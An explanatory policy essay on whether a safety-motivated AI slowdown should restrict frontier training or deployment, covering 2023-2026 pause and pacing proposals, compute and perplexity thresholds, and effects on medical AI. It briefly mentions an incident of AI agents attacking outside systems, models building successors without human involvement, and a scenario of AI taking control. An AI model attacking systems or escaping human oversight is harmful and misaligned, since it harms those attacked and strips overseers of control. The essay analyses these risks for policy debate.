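# Should a safety-motivated AI slowdown target frontier development or the deployment of existing models?

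## What developing and deploying an AI model involve

People who want to slow artificial intelligence for safety's sake disagree about whether to slow development or deployment. Development is all the work that produces a new or more capable model. Deployment is putting a finished model to use, inside or outside the company that built it. A government could halt development without shutting down any chatbot or hospital program already running, or it could let companies train any model they like but forbid them to release it. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It is sharpest in medicine, where a halt to training may look prudent but wider use of existing models (those already released when a slowdown begins) might save lives. The question became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive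 of the developer Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and called for slower progress. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

### One model, from the data centre to the hospital

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, makes a convenient example.

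Developing a language model begins with pretraining. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there may be a trillion or more. The developer feeds it text in fragments called tokens (one token is about three quarters of an English word), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch to improve the predictions. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that OpenAI's Astra was pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, in the Stargate data centre in Texas. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, 100,000 GPUs cost $4.8 million a day, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

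A training run of this size is probably the easiest step in the sequence to stop. It needs a large building, a great deal of electricity and chips from very few suppliers. A government could refuse permission beforehand or order a halt midway. The halt need not destroy anything, because engineers save copies of the model as they go and can resume from the last one.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions reliably. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of this work is alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* listed reinforcement learning and alignment beside pretraining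 as the big bets behind the model. The computing time required ranges from an afternoon on a few chips for a minor adjustment to weeks in a data centre. Post-training is hard for outsiders to detect, and a developer can repeat it many times on one pretrained model, so a rule that covers only giant pretraining runs will miss much of it.

Developers can also choose to slow or pause development themselves. According to Berkowitz, OpenAI said in August that it would slow Astra's development because of cybersecurity concerns. A Yicai headline that month reported that the company was suspending frontier training for two weeks.

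The model then undergoes safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), invented facts, health conversations, deception of users, and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent safety laboratory, ran some of the evaluations. 吕 reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's critical threshold for cyber ability. With suitable tools and permissions, it can find unknown software flaws and devise new attacks on well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance.

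Testing takes expert labour and, above all, time, during which the model earns nothing from customers. The results can lead a developer to withhold all or part of a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such decision. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. A worse result might have delayed the launch, but the trained model would still have existed on the company's servers.

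Internal deployment is the use of a model, often unreleased, by its developer's own staff for the company's work, including AI research. It can begin before the public has heard of the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), its engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Internal deployment takes computing power that could have served customers or trained another model. A rule could forbid internal use until testing is complete, or forbid only the use of a model to build its successor. Someone inside the company would have to check compliance with either rule, because internal use isn't visible from outside.

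This stage matters so much to the debate because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building their more capable successors, so that each generation shortens the wait for the next. How far this has gone depends partly on how it is measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as three.

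Those two findings are closer than they look, since 1.9 is just short of a doubling and METR reported some weeks later. But they suggest that the company's own threshold is close, and Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to the model in this example, "High" for AI self-improvement.

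Releasing a model means making it available outside the developer's organisation. The developer can offer a product such as ChatGPT, a programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, or the weights (the trained parameters) as a download. OpenAI released Astra in steps. A limited set of organisations got access on the first day, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users, users of its programming interface and customers of Amazon's cloud service over the following days. 吕 added that trusted cybersecurity organisations got access first and that OpenAI restricted advanced cyber tasks.

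So a release is seldom all or nothing. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms: Fable, for everyone, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. When the company launched the first pair in June, it sent Fable users' queries on some risky topics to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A regulator could likewise block a release outright or restrict it by customer or subject. It could also order a developer to switch a model off later, but only if the developer still holds the only copy, because weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

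Adoption comes last. In a hospital, managers choose a product, lawyers settle who may see patient data, technicians connect the software to the electronic record, and clinicians try it on their own cases before they rely on it. The model may be the cheapest part. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2 and $40 per million output tokens, so drafting a 500-token note from a 3,000-token consultation transcript costs 4.4 cents. Integrating the software, training staff and checking the output cost far more, mostly in staff time. The hospital can switch the product off, a medical regulator can forbid a particular use, and the developer can retire the model on which the product depends, whereas a halt to frontier training would leave the product in use.

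### Three kinds of medical AI

"AI in medicine" covers at least three kinds of software, and a slowdown would affect them very differently. In October 2026, the health policy research organisation KFF released a podcast episode, *AI: Does Europe Have the Answer?*, about the American debate over a slowdown or pause and Europe's choice of binding rules instead.

Narrow medical AI is software built for one clinical task, such as reading mammograms. A specialist company or university group trains it on images labelled by doctors, using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. Regulators commonly treat it as a medical device and evaluate it for its stated purpose. It cannot write code or plan a cyberattack, and few people who worry about frontier AI are concerned about these systems. A pause on frontier training would not affect them unless the rule was carelessly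 drafted.

Patients and doctors can use general chatbots for medical questions without a hospital's approval. A patient might describe a rash to ChatGPT, or a doctor might ask Claude about a drug interaction. These chatbots run on frontier models or closely related ones, and their makers know that people use them this way. The health chapter of OpenAI's system card for Astra, for example, includes HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and mental health tests with simulated users. A halt to training would leave the present chatbots in place and delay better ones. A restriction on releasing general-purpose models would directly affect patients, even if it were meant only to stop hackers.

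A company might sell clinics a product built on a frontier model, such as a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, or one that summarises a long record before an appointment. The company writes the surrounding software, which uses the developer's model through a programming interface. The product can improve when the developer releases a better model, even if the company changes little of its own software. During a pause in training, the product would keep working but lose that source of improvement. It would stop working if a rule took the underlying model off the market.

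The differences also affect what counts as evidence. A trial in which software helps radiologists find more breast cancers is a good reason to buy mammography software, but it is weak evidence that a chatbot gives sound advice about chest pain and no reason to train a larger general-purpose model.

### Pause, pacing and compute thresholds

A pause is a halt to a stated activity, such as training above a given scale, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) took it as widely agreed that a moratorium would not withdraw current systems or ban academic research on them. Under such a moratorium, a hospital could keep using the AI systems it already has.

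Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping training. Amodei describes it as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have done so. The term was in use before the September essay. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The people who distinguish pacing from a pause consider the difference important. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

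Either policy must specify which models it covers. The usual method is a compute threshold, set as a total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. A pause would use such a threshold to impose a prohibition rather than the duties these laws impose.

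A standard approximation gives the operations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a line at 10²⁶ and two invented runs, each on 100,000 chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for two dollars an hour.

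| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Operations | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Time on the chips | about 5 days | about 35 days |
| Chip rental | about $25 million | about $167 million |
| Position | below the line | above the line |

A pause at this threshold would allow the smaller run but block the larger one. The developer of the larger model could, however, cut its training data to 16 trillion tokens, which would bring total compute down to 9.6 × 10²⁵, and legally train a model that might be nearly as capable. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. As researchers find more efficient methods, a fixed threshold will allow more capable models. Whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total depends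 on how the rule is written.

### The four possible answers

With development and deployment as separate targets, there are four things a person could want.

- Slow development only. Companies would pause or pace frontier training, while hospitals and everyone else went on adopting existing models, perhaps faster than now.
- Slow deployment only. Companies would train as they pleased, and controls would fall on which models they release, to whom and with what safeguards.
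- Slow both, on the view that existing models already do harm, or that the money and experience from their use feed the next round of training.
- Slow neither, and rely on ordinary law, competition and better safeguards, because delay has victims too.

Internal deployment can also be part of development, because a developer's own researchers may use a finished model to build the next one. Anyone who wants to slow deployment therefore has to decide whether to include this internal use. Excluding it leaves recursive self-improvement untouched, but including it slows development as well.

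## What the proposals to pause or slow AI would restrict

Most plans to slow AI since 2023 target development. None of the main plans would withdraw all the AI now in use, and only two, both from 2023, would affect any of it. The plans differ over which parts of development to restrict. In 2023 the debate was mostly about stopping training runs. By the end of 2026 it was also about how soon a company may use a finished model to help develop the next one.

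### The calls of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to the pause quickly.

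The restriction applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could still sell GPT-4, build products on it and train weaker models. The signatories wrote that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general, and they wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. A hospital trying out GPT-4 that April could have continued as before, though it might not have had a better model by the autumn.

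The letter set no compute threshold, and a developer cannot measure whether a model is "more powerful than GPT-4" before training it. A limit defined by a named model also covers more companies as the technology improves. Applied literally in December 2026, this one would stop nearly every company that trains a general-purpose chatbot, including those far behind the frontier.

Doctors joined the calls for a pause in May 2023. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* (2023) reports that an article in *BMJ Global Health* called for a moratorium on AI research until governments properly regulate both the development and the use of AI. Most of the harms the doctors cited come from use, including voter manipulation, surveillance systems in China and at least 75 other countries, weapons that select and attack people without supervision, and the ill health that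 follows job loss. A halt to research would not restrict surveillance systems that are already running.

The article's abstract is more carefully worded than the press release. In it the doctors echo calls for a moratorium on "self-improving" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could learn the full range of human tasks and make itself better at them. They also ask for a ban on certain types and applications of AI. The moratorium would therefore apply to a kind of development that had barely begun in 2023, while the bans could apply to software already in use. The doctors accepted that AI might transform medicine, and none of their examples suggests they had mammography software in mind.

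*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a pause that would begin only if a frontier model failed a safety test. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to create a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause work, and other developers would pause similar work once notified. The developer would then investigate and add safeguards, and work would resume once certain safety thresholds were reached.

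The failure would stop four things:

- training of the failed model and of similar models, including fine-tuning
- deployment of the failed model and of similar models
- full access to similar models that developers have already deployed
- publication of related research, which might help others to reproduce the capability.

For a hospital, the most important restriction is the one on deployed models. Suppose a developer finds that its next model can design a new pathogen, and that last year's model has a similar architecture and training data. The developer would have to restrict last year's model too. A clinic whose note-taking software relies on that model could then lose the service because of a test on a model it had never used. The developer might instead block only questions about biology, which would leave the note-taking software working. How many models would be restricted depends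 on which ones count as similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave that open. They conclude that developers should keep the weights of frontier models private so that such restrictions can work.

The ban on fine-tuning is also hard to write, because the developer is supposed to make the failed model safer during the pause, and Alaga and Schuett list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the ways to do it. A workable rule would have to permit some post-training of a dangerous model and forbid the rest.

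Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in why developers would comply. Developers might pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They might make a collective agreement to pause. They might all use one auditor and agree to stop if any model the auditor tests fails. Or the law might require both the tests and the pause. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the versions that rest on agreement, because competitors may break it by agreeing to stop work at the same time. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

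### The September plan

The leading proposals of 2026 came from inside the AI companies. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on the agreements that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) noted that the company gave few specifics and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down.

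Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, thought the employees who signed the July statement on pacing had a narrower aim. In a comment that Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) reproduces, Eth compared pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the back of the car unless someone can turn it off. Eth added, "Almost everyone signing the letter wants better chatbots and doctors and science". If Eth is right, the signatories wanted to limit the fastest kind of development and were happy to see AI spread through the economy.

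In the first of his two essays, published on 12 September, Amodei explained why he now supported slowing down. He had rejected the idea in 2023 because he thought nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he thought studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a lot from current models about how alignment fails. He was also alarmed by AI's growing role in building AI, and by an incident that summer in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside computer systems. He now thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

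Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

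The first step was the only firm commitment, and only Anthropic made it. Evaluators could tell the public whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but their presence doesn't slow anything. Only the limits on progress would restrict companies, and Amodei had not yet proposed a number or said which stage they would apply to.

That may have made the plan easier to endorse. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, recalls that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed to it within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most frontier models run on, dissented. The plan had less political support. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

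The White House nevertheless moved some way towards the plan. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. That part of the accord would place outside observers in the companies to see training and internal deployment, but observers alone cannot stop a training run or withdraw a product from a hospital.

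### The November rules

The second essay, published on 30 November, is much more definite. Amodei sets out five principles for a federal law, which, as Parekh summarises them, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block a release or internal training.
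- Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

These rules would apply to training, internal deployment and release. They are broader than the pause proposed in 2023, which covered only training, but less strict, because a company with good enough safeguards could continue at every stage. They don't provide for withdrawing a model already on the market.

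Amodei considered two ways to enforce a slower pace. A government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research and development, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until safeguards catch up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei was open to both but preferred the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A cap on research computing would slow careful and careless companies alike. It would not affect the computers that answer doctors' questions, provided the rule separated research from service to customers.

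Zvi Mowshowitz seems fairly relaxed about present AI models but wants far more caution about future ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that safeguards do in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving the economic and social effects. But he thinks Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is still badly inadequate for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

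### The wait before AI improves AI

The waiting period is the most unusual of the five principles. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks this could become possible in the near future and that no company should attempt it. He wants a principled line somewhere between the two, and proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

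Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic regards this as an experiment, and Amodei says the period may get longer.

The wait only bars Anthropic's staff from using a new model to make later models more capable. It begins when the new model's training ends, so it does not restrict that training run. Researchers may prepare the next run during the wait, or even start it, using their own skill and older models. Anthropic could sell the new model to hospitals on the first day, and its staff could immediately use it for safety and security work, which Parekh confirms is exempt, and presumably for answering customers' emails.

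Under this design, an outside customer with early access might use the new model for AI research before Anthropic's own researchers could. Anthropic can prevent this by holding back the release or by forbidding such research in its terms of service, but the proposed law would have to prevent it for everyone.

How much time a wait gains depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose that researchers using the old model work *a* times as fast as they would without AI, and that the new model would raise this to *b* times. During a wait of *w* days they continue at the old speed, so the wait sets them back by

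delay = w × (1 − a/b)

METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 for Anthropic, as noted in the last section. If the previous model gave a speed-up of 1.5 (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would delay progress by about three days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 13 to 19. If the new model doubled the researchers' speed, the delay would be seven days for the 14-day wait and 45 days for the 90-day wait. The delay is small while AI helps only modestly, but it approaches the full length of the wait as the new model takes over nearly all of the work.

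The wait also limits how fast the whole loop can run. If a model must be 14 days old before it can help build its successor, at most 26 generations can build on one another in a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the limit is four to six. About ten weeks passed between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a 14-day wait would allow a far faster pace than the present one. A 90-day wait would set the limit close to the present pace or below it, depending on how large an improvement counts as significant.

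Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. He makes clear that this assumes research stops entirely during each wait. At the speeds in the first example above, six waits would gain about 18 days.

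Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors must do the same. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), under which a company would stop frontier development even if its competitors did not. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, also contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

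A company can reasonably defend pausing only if its rivals do. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the commenter RogerDearnaley asked readers to suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. In that case, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But the argument depends entirely on those two numbers, and people inside a company have an obvious motive to believe that their own is the higher one. It also leaves out the chance that one company's stopping would persuade governments to act, which is the purpose of the second half of SURA.

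### Anthropic's delays in training and release

The 14-day wait was one of several measures that Amodei described in the essay, and press reports sometimes conflated the others. Johnson opens by reporting that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model and spending six weeks on new protections for it. But in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, the six weeks apply to pretraining. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

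Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models is separate from its pretraining delay and has no fixed length. The company recently stopped general release until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and some launches slipped as a result. It also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic has therefore slowed training, internal deployment and release to some degree, but it has not restricted its existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay does not affect their availability.

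Six weeks is longer than the larger of the two invented training runs in the last section, which took 35 days on the chips. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Archimedes, a sceptical commenter on LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on post-training, as it might have done anyway. That is possible, because a delay to pretraining does not restrict post-training.

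Still, Anthropic has done some things it would not need to do if it were only pretending. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already reassigned dozens of technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others, including some senior capabilities leads, were now making the same move. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Outsiders may be able to judge the rest, since Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have evaluators inside the company.

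### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes these as limits for AI laboratories to agree on.

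Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a threshold that a company may cross once it has shown good safeguards is a condition rather than a fixed limit. Amodei's fifth principle works the same way. How much either would restrict companies depends on who judges the safeguards and whether they ever refuse approval.

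The two OpenAI executives suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. The tester runs the model over a passage it has not seen and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *T* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

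Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

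The proposal is more urgent because progress has recently sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same text from the company's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the recent rate, a developer would cross the range that Pachocki singled out in about seven weeks, compared with about eleven months at the earlier rate. That leaves little time to negotiate a limit once models reach the range.

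A limit on perplexity would mainly restrict pretraining. OpenAI measured perplexity on base models, before post-training, and a developer can track it during a training run and stop at the limit. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would not loosen as training methods became more efficient. But a company that stopped at the limit could still make its model more useful through post-training and better tools, and then release it. Pachocki accounts for some of this by calling for "other measurements" besides perplexity and for developers to agree how to test such models by the time anyone first uses them, which would include internal deployment.

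The number is also hard to compare between companies. David Manheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Two models might predict a 100-word passage equally well, so that the sum in brackets is −90 for both. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.69, while a model that splits it into 180 scores 0.50 and looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's private codebase could be used only if OpenAI let its rivals see it or test on it.

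Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right about reinforcement learning, the limit would shift development from huge pretraining runs to post-training, which is less visible.

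### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November, a group of non-profit organisations including the American consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a report in Claims Journal, the plaintiffs are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

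The suit has a similar target to the 2023 letter, but a court order would bind the companies and would not have to expire after six months. The order would also have to define "development" more exactly than the letter did. If it covered only large training runs, companies could continue to improve their existing models through post-training. If it covered every improvement, it might prevent a developer from correcting medical errors made by a chatbot that patients already use.

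### The proposals by stage

The proposals would mostly leave existing models in use. The BMJ group would ban certain applications, and Alaga and Schuett would restrict deployed models that resemble one that has failed a test. No other proposal listed would withdraw existing models. A hospital could keep its present AI tools under almost any of these plans, although its supplier might have to wait longer for a better model. A dash in the table means that the proposal states no restriction at that stage.

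| Proposal | Training | Internal deployment | Release | Use of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Halt above GPT-4's level for at least six months | – | – | – |
| *BMJ Global Health* article, May 2023 | Halt to self-improving general AI until regulation is in place | – | – | Ban on certain applications |
| Coordinated pausing, September 2023 | Halt for a failed model and similar ones | Containment of the failed model | Halt for a failed model and similar ones | Limits on models similar to the failed one |
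| Embedded evaluators (Amodei's September essay and the White House accord) | Observation only | Observation only | – | – |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | No training past a threshold without matching safeguards | Risk assessment, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before work on the next model | Block on models that fail tests or lack matching safeguards | – |
| Anthropic's own measures, autumn 2026 | Delay of at least six weeks to the next pretraining run | 14-day wait before capabilities research, and limited use of one model | Pause in general release until classifiers improve | – |
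| OpenAI's proposals, November 2026 | No crossing of a capability limit without safeguards | Agreed tests by the time of first use | – | – |
| Public Citizen and others' lawsuit, November 2026 | Halt for the most advanced models | – | – | – |

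## The case for slowing frontier training while using existing models more widely

Most of the plans in the last section would leave existing models in use. Some people go further and think companies should train new frontier models slowly or not at all, while hospitals and laboratories make far more use of the models they can already buy. Their argument for doing both has four premises.

1. The gravest risks come from capabilities that no existing model has, such as building a more capable successor without human help.
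2. People know the risks of existing models better, and can correct them.
3. Hospitals and other users have barely begun to exploit existing models, so much of the benefit of AI needs no new training.
4. People can reverse a delay in training, but they cannot reverse a catastrophe.

The claims about future capabilities and reversibility support slowing training, while the other two support using existing models more widely. A person could accept either pair without the other. For example, a doctor could want more AI in clinics without having a view about frontier training.

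The claim about future capabilities matters most, because both halves of the position depend on it. If an existing model could already cause a catastrophe, spreading it would be reckless and a halt to training would come too late. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, make a similar point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Once someone has trained a model whose use could cause catastrophic harm, they argue, governments must control its use as well as further training. They want training to stop before that happens.

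The premise was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, because existing models include Astra, which has a critical rating for cyber ability. It is still plausible for loss of control, but less so for cyberattacks. A slowdown based on it also has to cover internal deployment for AI research, since the first model able to build its successor would probably be in use inside a company before anyone outside could buy it.

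The weakest premise is that people can correct the risks of existing models. A developer can retrain a chatbot that gives bad advice about a drug, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. People also correct only the faults they notice, and medicine has a patchy record of looking for them. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) cites a finding by El Fassi and colleagues that almost half of the medical AI tools they examined lacked clinical validation, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised them. Existing models are surely better understood than future ones, since doctors know more about the faults of a model they have used for a year than about those of a model nobody has trained. But a risk that doctors understand can still be too large to accept.

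### What a delay costs

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes the argument from reversibility in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He writes that if people wait until they can build superintelligence safely, almost everyone will still get the rewards, but if they rush, they could lose everything. He concedes that waiting would postpone cures, which he calls "a real cost".

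A rough inequality shows how much the argument needs. Suppose that a delay of *T* years lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *r*, that the catastrophe would kill *P* people, and that new models would have saved *L* more lives a year than existing models could. Counting only those lives, the delay is worthwhile if

r × P > L × T

Suppose a two-year delay leads to a million additional deaths a year, in a world of eight billion people. The delay would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. Someone who thinks the risk is around 10% will find that threshold very low.

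But nobody has measured *r*, the reduction that the delay achieves. It could be zero if researchers waste the time, or negative if a less careful rival takes the lead. The inequality also explains why people who want to slow training care whether existing models are underused. The more lives existing models can save, the smaller *L* becomes, and the less is lost by delaying.

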